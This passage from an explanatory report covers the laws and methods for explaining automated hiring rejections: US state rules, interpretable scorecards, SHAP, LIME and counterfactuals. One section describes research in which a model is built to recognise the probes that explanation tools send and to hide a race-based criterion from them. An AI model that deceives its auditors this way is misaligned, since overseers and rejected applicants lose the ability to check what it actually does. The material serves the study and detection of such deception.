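Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and the U.S. Justice Department filed its own complaint. KPA's *Colorado Workplace Compliance News Resources* reports that a federal court blocked enforcement of the law on 27 April, less than three weeks before the governor signed its replacement.

Accounts differ on whether the order affects enforcement of the new Act. KPA treats it as a block on the original law and says the replacement law supersedes the case's immediate practical impact. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes enforcement as still suspended, and Staney wrote on 3 December that the hold would last until two weeks after the judge rules. The later accounts suggest that the attorney general won't be able to enforce the Act on its first day.

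Staney adds that the adopted rules were not yet final at that point. The statute still applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, despite the hold and the remaining formalities. An employer that waits for the court's ruling before complying could be unable to explain months of earlier rejections. Employers must also keep, for at least three years after each decision, records showing that they complied.

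### California's narrower rules

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's Act but apply to fewer employers. Zweifel-Keegan explains that, to be covered, a business must have annual revenue of roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or make more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

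For the California rules to apply, the software must also replace human decision-making completely or almost completely. The rules do not cover a decision if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The manager who glances at red candidates before rejecting them would probably not meet these conditions. A recruiter who considers both the score and the application would meet them, so the rules would not apply. In Colorado, the law would presume that the score mattered, and the same employer would have to produce evidence that it did not.

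Where the California rules apply, they can give an applicant more detail. The employer must tell her in advance how the software works, what kinds of information affect its output and what part people play. If she asks afterwards, the employer must tell her the software's purpose, its output about her, how it processed her information to produce that output, and how the employer used it. That would include the score of 63 and the parameters behind it. In Colorado, by contrast, the employer must make the main disclosure without being asked, which matters because many rejected applicants won't know they have a right to ask.

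California employers must also let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a person who can overturn them. In hiring, an employer is exempt from this requirement if it uses the software only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Applicants keep their right to information even then. An employer that uses the points formula would struggle to show that it qualifies for the exemption without evidence that a career gap is related to ability to do the job.

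Separate civil rights regulations took effect in California in October 2025. The law firm Seyfarth says they clarify that existing employment discrimination law covers automated systems.

### Illinois and the applicant's position

Illinois requires less explanation. Since January 2026, employers there have had to tell applicants when they use AI in recruitment or hiring, and the same law bans discriminatory uses. It doesn't entitle rejected applicants to reasons for the decision. An older Illinois law covers AI analysis of video interviews. Before the interview, the employer must explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it assesses, and get the applicant's consent.

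Other American rules on hiring software, such as New York City's audit law, mainly concern discrimination, as do lawsuits such as *Mobley v. Workday*. A later section covers discrimination.

The table shows what the applicant who scored 63 could expect under each of these laws.

| Law | When it covers her | What the employer owes her | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Her score, or information behind it, is a consumer report | A copy of the report, a summary of her rights and a way to dispute errors; no reasons | The copy before a final rejection; a further notice afterwards |
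| Colorado, from January 2027 | The score materially influenced her rejection | Notice of the software; a plain account of its role; on request, details of the tool, her data, corrections and, if commercially reasonable, human review | Notice before use; account within 30 days of the decision; details within 15 days of a request; review acknowledged within 10 days and finished within 45 |
| California, from January 2027 | A large enough employer let software reject her without real human involvement | Notice of how the software works; on request, her score, how the software produced it and how the employer used it; an opt-out or appeal unless the hiring exception applies | Notice by the time the employer collects her data; access normally within 45 days of a request |
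| Illinois | The employer used AI in hiring | Notice that it uses AI; no reasons | The law leaves the timing to state rules |

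## Choosing a screening tool that can be explained

When an employer chooses a screening tool, often long before anyone applies, it largely settles how well it can explain its rejections. With the points formula, it can tell every applicant exactly where she lost points, whereas with a black box it has to work out the reasons afterwards using methods that can fail. Under EU law, the employer can't use the tool's complexity as an excuse.

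### The case against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for choosing an interpretable model is in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that need no separate explanation instead of attaching explanations to black boxes.

Post-hoc explanations often come from a simpler model that imitates the black box. Rudin, like Afroogh and colleagues, argues that such an imitation must sometimes be wrong. If it agreed with the black box 90% of the time, an employer with 10,000 applicants would have about 1,000 wrong explanations and no way to tell which they were.

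An imitation can also match the black box's outputs while relying on different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a model of its scores that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS might have produced those scores without using race separately. In hiring, an imitation could attribute a lower score to an applicant's career gap when the black box took off points for part-time work, if the same people tend to have both.

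Organisations accept these problems because they expect black boxes to be more accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for *structured data*, meaning data in columns with meaningful labels such as "years of experience". COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from one Florida county it was about as accurate as three rules a computer had learned. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. In a 2018 competition on credit data, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead submitted an interpretable model, which performed just as well and won a prize.

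Rudin's explanation is that when data are limited, many models are usually almost equally accurate, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. People can also improve a model they understand. When Rudin was predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by 1% at most, but interpreting the results and correcting the data improved it significantly.

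With simple models, staff also have fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 4% of forms with four entries.

Rudin admits that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing time to build, and that vendors would struggle to charge for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. One proposed remedy is to ban black boxes from some high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would make vendors report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

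The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to imitations of the black box, not to rerunning the black box itself without the career gap, which shows how the real model responds. Rudin doubts that such counterfactuals are enough, partly because they don't help a person combine the score with information the model never had. A recruiter who knows that the ten-month gap was parental leave can add back the five points the formula deducted, but wouldn't know how far to adjust a black box's score.

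### How scorecards and additive models work

A *scorecard* gives points for each factor and adds them up. The employer's formula is similar, although scorecards normally use whole numbers and often yes-or-no factors, such as 4 points for having at least three years of experience.

Staff can choose the points themselves, or a computer can learn them from past cases by searching for the scorecard with the lowest value of:

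Prediction error + λ × number of factors used

λ (lambda) is the penalty for complexity. If the error is the share of cases the model gets wrong and λ is 0.01, adding a factor is worthwhile only if it cuts that share by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because the number of possible scorecards grows very quickly with the number of factors, but Rudin reports that newer algorithms can solve moderately sized problems within minutes.

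A scorecard like the employer's assumes that every month of career gap matters equally. A *generalised additive model* drops this assumption by replacing each fixed weight with a curve:

Score = starting points + f₁(experience) + f₂(test mark) + f₃(skills) + f₄(career gap)

Each f is a curve that converts one input into points. Suppose the data showed that gaps of up to six months made no difference and each further month lowered the score by one point. The applicant's ten-month gap would then take four points off her score instead of five, and she would score 64. The employer could print the curve and mark her place on it. If the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a recruit will stay for 90 days, a further step converts the total into a probability.

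Some additive models include terms for pairs of inputs, such as f(experience, career gap), which could represent a rule that career gaps count against applicants only if they have less than five years of experience. The *explainable boosting machine*, a popular model of this kind, builds its curves from many small decision trees.

These models can still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that the learned curves can be too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know about the field. An employer would struggle to defend a curve that penalised a seven-month employment gap more than an eight-month one. Koike's alternative restricts each pair of inputs to a simple shape, and on six datasets it was about as accurate as standard additive models.

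### What simplicity costs in accuracy

Researchers often compare models by their AUC. For a model that predicts who will stay in a job, this is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen person who stayed above a randomly chosen person who left. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Some recent results support Rudin. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested models on 24 real-world datasets. Explainable boosting machines had an average AUC of 0.9080. LightGBM, a black-box method that combines many decision trees, averaged 0.9094, so it ranked only about 14 more pairs correctly in every 10,000. XGBoost, a similar method, was within 0.0001 of the explainable boosting machines. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), explainable boosting machines beat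 XGBoost.

A larger comparison, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), is less favourable. It is a continuously updated benchmark of 51 datasets that uses Elo ratings, as chess does. A lead of 400 points means that a method should win about 91% of comparisons. The table shows four of the 99 leaderboard entries that *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists. The last column shows how much lower, on average, the error of the best method on each dataset was than that entry's.

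| Method | Can a person follow it? | Elo rating | Best method's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM | No | 1,411 | 17% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Mostly | 1,254 | 21% |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 34% |

These ratings imply that the explainable boosting machine would lose to LightGBM on about 71% of datasets, though usually not by much, and to Kumo-Tabular on about 98%. Kumo-Tabular is a *tabular foundation model*, which developers train on a huge number of other tables so that it can make predictions for a new table after seeing some examples from it. Such models didn't exist when Rudin wrote, and because of them, insisting on interpretability now means giving up more accuracy.

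The benchmark also does not test part of Rudin's argument. Rudin's claim is about projects in which people study the results and improve the data. Erickson and colleagues tested models on the data as they found it, without designing better inputs.

Evidence from hiring itself is scarce. Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, studied three large employers in Mexico whose new recruits had answered 42 questions about traits such as diligence and emotional control. The researchers used the answers from 8,119 applications to predict who would stay more than 90 days. Flexible models substantially outperformed logistic regression, a standard linear method. Random forests did best, with AUCs of 0.855, 0.891 and 0.914 at the three firms.

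This is evidence against assuming that a simple formula will do as well. But Alidaee and colleagues didn't test an additive model with curves, which might have narrowed the difference. An employer with structured data can reasonably start with an additive model and ask a vendor to show, on the employer's own past recruits, how much a black box would improve on it.

### CVs, essays and interviews

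The strongest reply to Rudin is that much of what applicants submit isn't structured data. A scorecard can count how often "managed" appears in a CV, but it can't distinguish someone who managed a team from someone whose team was badly managed. Language models handle such differences far better. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, called restricting machine learning to interpretable models "often a severe limitation". *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* similarly argues that such models can't adequately represent many real-world problems.

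Rudin's main answer for unstructured data comes from image classification. Some neural networks classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical heads or feathers from their training pictures, and they have been about as accurate as the black-box models they were adapted from. This is encouraging, but the same approach may not work for interviews or essays.

Interpretable models can also use bad criteria. The first of the three arrest rules applies only to men, and an employer that screened applicants by sex would be breaking the law in most countries. Anyone reading the rule can see the problem, which is an advantage over a black box. But people may not question a rule that seems plausible, such as the penalty for career gaps.

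### Letting a language model extract and a scorecard decide

An employer can use a language model to extract a short list of facts from the CV, and a published scorecard to turn those facts into a score. For the rejected applicant, the model would record four years of relevant experience, six matching skills and a ten-month gap, and cite the line of her CV that supports each entry. Her test mark would come directly from the test. The scorecard would then give her 63, and she could check everything that went into it.

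Researchers have built similar systems for other decisions. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), a language model writes ten yes-or-no questions in plain language and answers them for each case, and logistic regression combines the answers. One question in the credit example is whether someone's revolving debt is above a set threshold, which a loan officer can check against the credit report. When the language model judged the same credit cases directly, it did no better than chance. The researchers warn that using these answers as reasons in legally required credit notices would first require audits for fairness and hidden proxies.

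*Rule Forest* (2025) uses a simpler scorecard in which every "yes" counts equally, and applies it to choosing start-ups for investment. The method in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) finds the factors by asking a language model to explain the differences between pairs of texts. On online debates, it was about as good as established methods at predicting which arguments would persuade people. None of these systems has been shown to work for hiring, but the results suggest that using readable factors need not make predictions from text much less accurate.

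The reading step is still a black box, because nobody can fully explain why the model counted one of the applicant's jobs as relevant and not another. Suppose it overlooked two years of relevant work under an unusual job title and missed one skill she had described in different words. Her correct score would be 63 + 6 + 2 = 71, enough to pass. Unlike with an ordinary black box, she could spot both mistakes without knowing how the model made them.

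This protection depends on what the employer asks the model to extract. Gray and Rice contrast the fixed question of whether a candidate has a valid driving licence with asking AI whether the person is "likely to be a good driver". A licence is a fact that the applicant can prove. If the extraction step produces a mark out of ten for "leadership", the opaque judgement has only moved to an earlier stage, and the scorecard makes it look more objective than it is. The employer should therefore limit the model to facts that an applicant could confirm or correct, and leave anything that needs judgement to a person.

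### Whether the score predicts job performance

Before choosing a tool for its accuracy, an employer should find out what it predicts. Many developers lack the data to predict job performance. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) used one company's records, in which only 296 of nearly 49,000 applicants had performance ratings.

Developers can more easily predict what recruiters will do. The models in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) used CVs to predict who would pass screening (AUC 0.83) and whom hiring managers would then choose (AUC 0.68). The first figure measures how well the model matches recruiters' decisions, including any mistakes, though a vendor could quote it as proof of accuracy.

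Common screening criteria may also predict less than employers expect. Shafiq (2026), in *Decision Traces*, examined 10,765 insurance agents hired by one American company. None of the 3,597 skill keywords from their profiles significantly predicted that an agent would reach the company's sales threshold, after a strict correction for chance findings. Agents with insurance experience reached it less often than those without (28.0% versus 33.7%).

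Shafiq works for the company behind a scoring tool used in the study, so the company had a commercial interest in showing that keywords fail. The data also cover only people who were hired. Agents without experience may have had other strengths that got them the job, which would make experience look less useful than it is. Even so, the study is a good reason to test a plausible criterion before rejecting people for failing it.

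Even established selection methods predict only part of job performance. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed decades of research and lowered the estimates for many methods. The estimated correlation between general mental ability tests and job performance fell from 0.51 to 0.31, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions, had the highest estimate, at 0.42.

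A tool that works for one employer may fail for another. When Alidaee and colleagues applied each Mexican firm's model to the other firms, it did no better than chance, and traits that raised predicted retention at one firm could lower it at another. Rankings weren't very stable within a firm either. Models trained on separate halves of the same firm's data ranked applicants with average correlations of only 0.38 to 0.45. An applicant near the cut-off might pass or fail depending on which past recruits the developer included in the training data.

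### What to ask a vendor

Employers have the most bargaining power before they sign a contract. Gray and Rice recommend that developers disclose a tool's intended uses, training, test results, data practices and known limitations. An employer that also has to explain individual rejections needs more information than this.

| Ask for | A useful answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A full list of the information the tool uses about each applicant, and its sources | "Hundreds of signals", or outside data that the vendor won't identify |
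| Reasons for each result | The factors that changed one applicant's score, with evidence that they did | Fluent written reasons that nobody has tested against the model |
| Version | A record of the model, settings and instructions behind every score | Updates without notice, or old scores that the vendor can't reproduce |
| Test results | How well scores predicted performance in similar jobs, and how an interpretable model did on the same data | One accuracy figure with no statement of what the tool predicted |
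| Known limits | The jobs, applicants and document types on which the tool is unreliable or untested | No limits, or a claim that the tool is "bias free" |

Gray and Rice give an example of a useful disclosure about limits. A developer says that it trained a CV screener on one industry and never validated it for people with unusual educational backgrounds, so an employer arranges extra human review of the applications the tool flags.

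They also acknowledge that language models can't always reliably explain why they produced a particular output. In those cases, they suggest that employers describe the kinds of information that influenced the output, the output's role in the decision and what the human reviewer considered. That may not be enough under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, so if a vendor can offer nothing more, the employer may be unable to use its tool lawfully for automatic rejections in the EU.

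The employer should also ask for test access and a contractual right to the records it will need after a complaint. With test access, it can run the tool on a few old applications, ask the vendor to explain each score, change the factor the vendor cites and run the tool again. If the vendor attributes a low score to a career gap, but removing the gap never changes the score, the employer shouldn't give that reason to an applicant.

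## Working out the reasons for one rejection

The applicant lost five points for her career gap, but that doesn't show whether the gap was the main reason for her rejection. To rank it against her experience, test mark and skills, the employer has to compare her with someone else, and the ranking depends on who that is. The points formula is simple enough to work through by hand, so it's a good way to see how the methods people use on black-box models behave.

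### The same score against different baselines

A feature attribution divides the difference between an applicant's score and a baseline score among the inputs. Suppose the baseline is the average applicant, who has five years of relevant experience, a test mark of 65, six matching skills and a four-month gap, and who scores 71, eight points more than the rejected applicant. In a formula that only adds up separate effects, each input's share is its weight times the difference between her value and the baseline value. For experience, this is 3 × (4 − 5) = −3.

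The employer might instead compare her with a typical shortlisted applicant, who has seven years of experience, a test mark of 75, eight skills and a two-month gap, and scores 86. A third option is a baseline with every input set to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists both zeros and averages among the common choices.

| Input | Against the average applicant (71) | Against a typical shortlisted applicant (86) | Against zeros (20) |
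|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | −3 | −9 | +12 |
| Test mark | −2 | −6 | +24 |
| Skills | 0 | −4 | +12 |
| Career gap | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| Total | −8 | −23 | +43 |

Compared with the average applicant, the gap is tied for the biggest reason she fell short. Compared with the shortlisted applicant, it is tied for the smallest, and compared with a baseline of zeros, it is the only thing that counted against her. All three columns are correct. So if a law requires the employer to name a few principal reasons, the choice of baseline can determine whether she hears about the gap.

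The employer could also compare the applicant with only one group. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an invented dataset of two groups of people. Comparing one person with the whole dataset instead of with their own group moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another. If the employer compared the applicant only with people who had also taken ten months off, her gap would get a share of zero.

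The average applicant is the best of the table's three baselines for explaining why she didn't pass, because that person's score of 71 is just above the pass mark. Comparing her with the shortlisted applicant explains a 23-point gap, when she needed only seven more points to pass. An employer could get an even better baseline by averaging the applicants who scored in the low 70s. The shortlisted applicant is the right baseline for explaining why others got an interview and she didn't.

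### How Shapley values share out a score

Dividing up the score is easy here because each input has the same effect whatever the others are. When inputs interact, the usual tool is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee built the SHAP method on it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

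The calculation starts with the baseline applicant and replaces the inputs one at a time with the rejected applicant's own figures, noting how far the score moves at each step. Because the order can matter, it averages each input's effect over every possible order. With four inputs there are 24 orders. As a formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the share that goes to input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. v(S) is the score of a mixed applicant who has the rejected applicant's figures for the inputs in S and the baseline figures for the rest. The second bracket is the change in score when input i joins S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

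Suppose the employer adds a rule that deducts six more points from anyone who has both less than five years of experience and a gap of more than six months. Her score falls to 57. Neither fact triggers the deduction alone. If the calculation changes her experience before the gap, the deduction applies only once the gap changes, so the calculation assigns all six points to the gap. In the other order, it assigns them to experience. Each comes after the other in half of the orders, so each gets an average of −3 from the rule. Adding the −3 that each already had against the average applicant gives −6 for experience and −6 for the gap.

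This divides the lost points fairly, but it's a poor guide to what would have helped her. If her gap had been the average four months, she would have gained nine points, not six, because the whole extra deduction would have disappeared. A fifth year of experience would also have added nine, but the two changes together would have added only 12.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. The shares must add up to the score, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof settles which attribution is correct only after someone has chosen a baseline and decided what it means for an input to be "missing".

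The second choice causes trouble when inputs are related. One can either fill in the missing figures from the baseline, as above, or use the average score of real applicants who share the figures already filled in. Sarpong and Commey point out that these options agree only when the inputs are independent of each other.

The rival vendor's formula has no term for career gaps and also gives the applicant 63, compared with 68 for the average applicant. Filling in from the baseline gives experience −3, the test mark −2 and the gap nothing. The second option can give a different result. If people with ten-month gaps average four years of experience, compared with five for everyone, and are otherwise typical, learning about her gap first lowers the expected score by three points. Her experience then adds no further information. Averaging over the orders in which the facts can be learned gives experience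 and the gap −1.5 each.

An employer that used the second option could therefore tell her that her gap counted against her even though the formula doesn't include it. The figure describes what one could guess about her score from her gap, but she asked what the software did with the gap.

### Fitting a simpler model nearby with LIME

Another common method is *LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It makes up many variations on the applicant, gets the black box's score for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting the variations most like her more heavily. The weights in the formula then serve as the explanation.

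LIME would roughly recover the real weights in the employer's original formula. With the extra rule, the result depends on how much the variations differ from the applicant. If they all have less than five years of experience and gaps of more than six months, they all lose six points, so LIME can't detect the deduction. Wider variations would reveal the deduction, but LIME would show it as a gradual slope.

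The variations are also random, so two runs can give different answers. Sovrano and colleagues rated LIME 1 out of 5 for stability. An employer can reduce this problem by using many more variations, but it still has to choose how much they should differ from the applicant.

### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation doesn't divide up blame. It identifies a change that would have reversed the decision, which is close to what the EU's Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The method comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who search for the altered applicant x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

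λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

x stands for her real figures, f(x′) is the altered applicant's score and y′ is the target, here 70. The first part is a penalty for missing the target, and the second is a penalty for moving away from her real figures. The search repeats with a larger and larger λ until the score is close enough to the target.

The distance d needs care, because the inputs have different units. Reaching 70 takes another 2⅓ years of experience or another 17.5 marks on the test, so in raw numbers the change in experience looks smaller. But if the employer records experience in months, the comparison is 28 against 17.5, and the test mark looks closer. Wachter and colleagues deal with this by dividing each change by how much that input usually varies:

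d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, the typical gap between an applicant's figure and the median. If it is two years for experience and ten marks for the test, the distances are 1.17 and 1.75, and the method selects more experience. If most applicants are recent graduates whose experience typically differs by one year, the distance for experience rises to 2.33 and the method selects a better test mark. As with attributions, the result depends partly on who else applied.

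Wachter and colleagues tested several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Without scaling, the search produced nonsense, such as a grade-point average of 8.4. With the scaling above, and with race restricted to the two values in the data, the results made sense. For the two black students among the five examples, the counterfactual changed their race to white as well as changing their exam score, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

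For the rejected applicant, these changes to the original formula's inputs give the following results.

| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test mark of 77.5 instead of 60 | 70 | Pass |
| 6⅓ years of experience instead of 4 | 70 | Pass |
| Ten matching skills instead of six | 71 | Pass |
| No career gap | 68 | Rejection |

The last row shows a weakness of the method. A search for single changes that reverse the result would miss the gap, even though it lowered her score by five points and she fell short by only seven.

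### Changes she could make

Advice on how to get a better result next time is called *recourse*. Under the formula, an extra 2⅓ years of experience or an extra 17.5 marks on the test would add the same seven points. She might be able to retake the test within weeks, but she can't gain the experience until another employer hires her, and she can't undo the gap.

The inputs also affect each other. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, report the objection that counterfactuals usually change one figure while holding the rest fixed, which people can rarely do. If the applicant spends a year in a job that teaches her two of the required skills, she gains three points for experience and four for skills, and reaches 70. Under the standard counterfactual, which changes only her experience, she would need more than twice as long. To find the faster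 route, the employer would need to know how people acquire skills as well as how its formula works.

Advice that is correct when given can also stop working later. Bordt and colleagues used one model to generate counterfactuals for a typical person in a German credit dataset. Fewer than half of those counterfactuals worked on a second model that had made the same decision about that person. If the employer changes vendors or raises its pass mark while the applicant studies, she could do everything the advice suggested and still fail. The employer should say how long it expects the advice to hold, or say that it doesn't know.

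### Choosing among many counterfactuals

Even with four inputs, she could reach 70 in many ways by combining smaller improvements. The German credit dataset has 20 features, and Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in it. With that many, somebody has to choose which ones an applicant sees.

Huang and Grote argue that the right counterfactual to give a rejected applicant depends on whether she wants to change a future decision or challenge a past one. To change a future decision, she needs to know about things she can alter. To challenge a past one, she mostly needs to know about things that shouldn't have counted, such as race or sex, which she usually can't alter. One counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. A counterfactual also doesn't have to describe the smallest possible change. If she would have passed as a man, she has grounds for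 complaint even if a few more marks on the test would also have been enough.

A model that rejects an applicant might still reject her if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Ruling this out means testing combinations of features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of suspect features. Wachter and colleagues add that a counterfactual which doesn't mention race isn't evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

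Sometimes the relevant fact isn't in the model. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a jobseeker with bipolar disorder whose case concerned personality tests used to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. It would have helped Behm to learn that a better test result would have led to an interview. But Behm would still have had to connect the result to the disorder and show that the disorder didn't affect the work.

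Their remedy is to let applicants ask their own questions. A rejected applicant could submit a limited number of altered applications and see each result, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. This makes it harder for the employer to show her only the convenient answers, and it lets her use what she knows and the employer doesn't. Research on users gives the idea some support. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021, in which interactive features improved people's understanding the most but were the least used.

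The limit on queries protects the model and other people's data. Someone could work out the whole points formula from four well-chosen queries. That would do the employer little harm, but a vendor that sells one model to many employers has more to lose. Somebody also has to pay for the case workers. Huang and Grote accept that drawbacks like these could reasonably count against their proposal.

They also point out that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find mistakes in the data, and that showing people the recorded figures is easier.

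### When two methods give different reasons

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures is the share of the top few features that two explanations have in common. The first two columns of the baseline table score 0.5 on this measure for their top two reasons, because both include experience but one adds the gap and the other the test mark.

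For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the seven features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on the German credit data, which has more features. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but two other methods had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored individual pixels.

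Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP two-thirds of the time, often because of its theory or its popularity. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The group was small and the study dates from 2022, but a vendor's data scientist may be no better able to resolve these conflicts today.

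One response is to train models so that explanation methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control the amount of disagreement during training. This could spare developers some confusion, but two methods that agree can both be misleading, especially if they share an assumption.

Researchers have recently turned from asking which method is right to asking what each one assumes. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution rests on assumptions, and that asking which of two is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. The employer's formula supports their argument, since −3 and −9 are both correct figures for the applicant's experience. But not every disagreement comes down to assumptions. If two methods conflict over whether a higher test mark would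 have raised her score, rerunning the model with a higher mark can settle it.

### Explanations that hide the model or ignore it

A developer can also build a model to deceive the explanation method, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP both test a model on made-up variations of a person, many of which look unlike anyone real. The researchers built a system that could usually tell real people from made-up ones. It judged real people by race, for example, and made-up ones by something harmless. The explanations then tended to report the harmless factor, although SHAP was harder to fool than LIME.

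A hiring tool could do the same with career gaps, penalising them in every genuine application while producing attributions that never include them. Realistic test applications are a better check than artificial ones, because the tool can't easily treat them differently without also mistreating genuine applicants.

Explanations can also fail to reflect the model without anyone intending it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers. This erased what the classifiers had learned, so explanations of it should have changed completely. With some popular methods, the highlighted areas barely changed, so those methods were mostly picking out edges in the picture. Other methods passed the test.

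Bordt and colleagues report a similar problem with data in tables. They trained one classifier to detect breast cancer with 96% accuracy and another of the same type on randomly shuffled diagnoses. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. SHAP may have described both models accurately, but a person who saw only the explanation couldn't have known that one of the classifiers was useless. This is a good reason not to treat a plausible list of factors as evidence that a hiring tool works.

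### Explanations from an interested party

Many of these methods began as tools to help developers find faults in their own models. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. A rejected applicant is in an adversarial context, because the employer may expect her to use the explanation against it. An employer that expects this has a reason to choose the explanation that is hardest to contest.

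It could pick the shortlisted baseline, report that experience and test mark were her main weaknesses, and leave out the gap, all without lying or building a deceptive model. Bordt and colleagues list other choices that an outsider would struggle to challenge, including the method, its settings and the model. In one of their tests, a linear model and a random forest (which combines many decision trees) made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their explanations could differ even when their predictions for a person matched.

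They conclude that complicated models have no unique, true reason for a decision, so after-the-fact explanations are unsuitable when the two sides have opposing interests. An examiner who can query the model should ignore the employer's explanations and test the model directly.

Their advice on testing is sound, but their conclusion applies more to attributions than to counterfactuals. There may be no single correct answer to how much of her rejection was due to the gap, but "without the gap you would have scored 68" is either true or false, and anyone with access to the model can check it. The employer can still mislead her by choosing which true statements to give her, but letting her ask her own questions largely prevents this.

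### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Suppose the employer's explanation is honest and the applicant thinks it reveals a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that the explanation still won't give her sufficient grounds to have the decision overturned.

Freiesleben and colleagues start from how people use explanations to find errors. LIME might indicate to a rejected applicant that, for people like her, a higher test mark lowers the score. That conflicts with common sense, so she suspects that the model is wrong. They prove that, even if her intuition is correct and LIME's simple formula fits the model well, she can conclude only that the model is wrong about somebody similar to her, and it may still be right about her. They prove comparable results for counterfactuals and for Anchors,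 a method that finds simple rules sufficient to fix a model's decision. Most models make errors somewhere, so finding that the model is wrong about somebody similar is weak evidence that it is wrong in any one case.

The proofs don't cover Shapley values, though Freiesleben and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold more widely. They also deliberately set aside objections based on discrimination. If a counterfactual shows that the applicant would have passed had she been a man, she doesn't need to prove that she would have been good at the job. Huang and Grote require only that an explanation show a serious possibility of error, so that someone reviews the case. An explanation can do that and still fall short of what Freiesleben and colleagues require for a reversal.

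They identify three kinds of evidence that should reverse a decision by the employer's own standards. The most familiar is a wrong input. If correcting it changes the result, the employer can defend the rejection only by doubting its own model. In her case, correcting the recorded gap to four months would still leave her below 70.

The applicant may also have relevant information that the model never used. For example, she could show that she kept her skills up to date during her ten months away, so the usual reason for penalising a gap doesn't apply to her. A fixed formula can't account for this, so somebody has to judge how much it should count.

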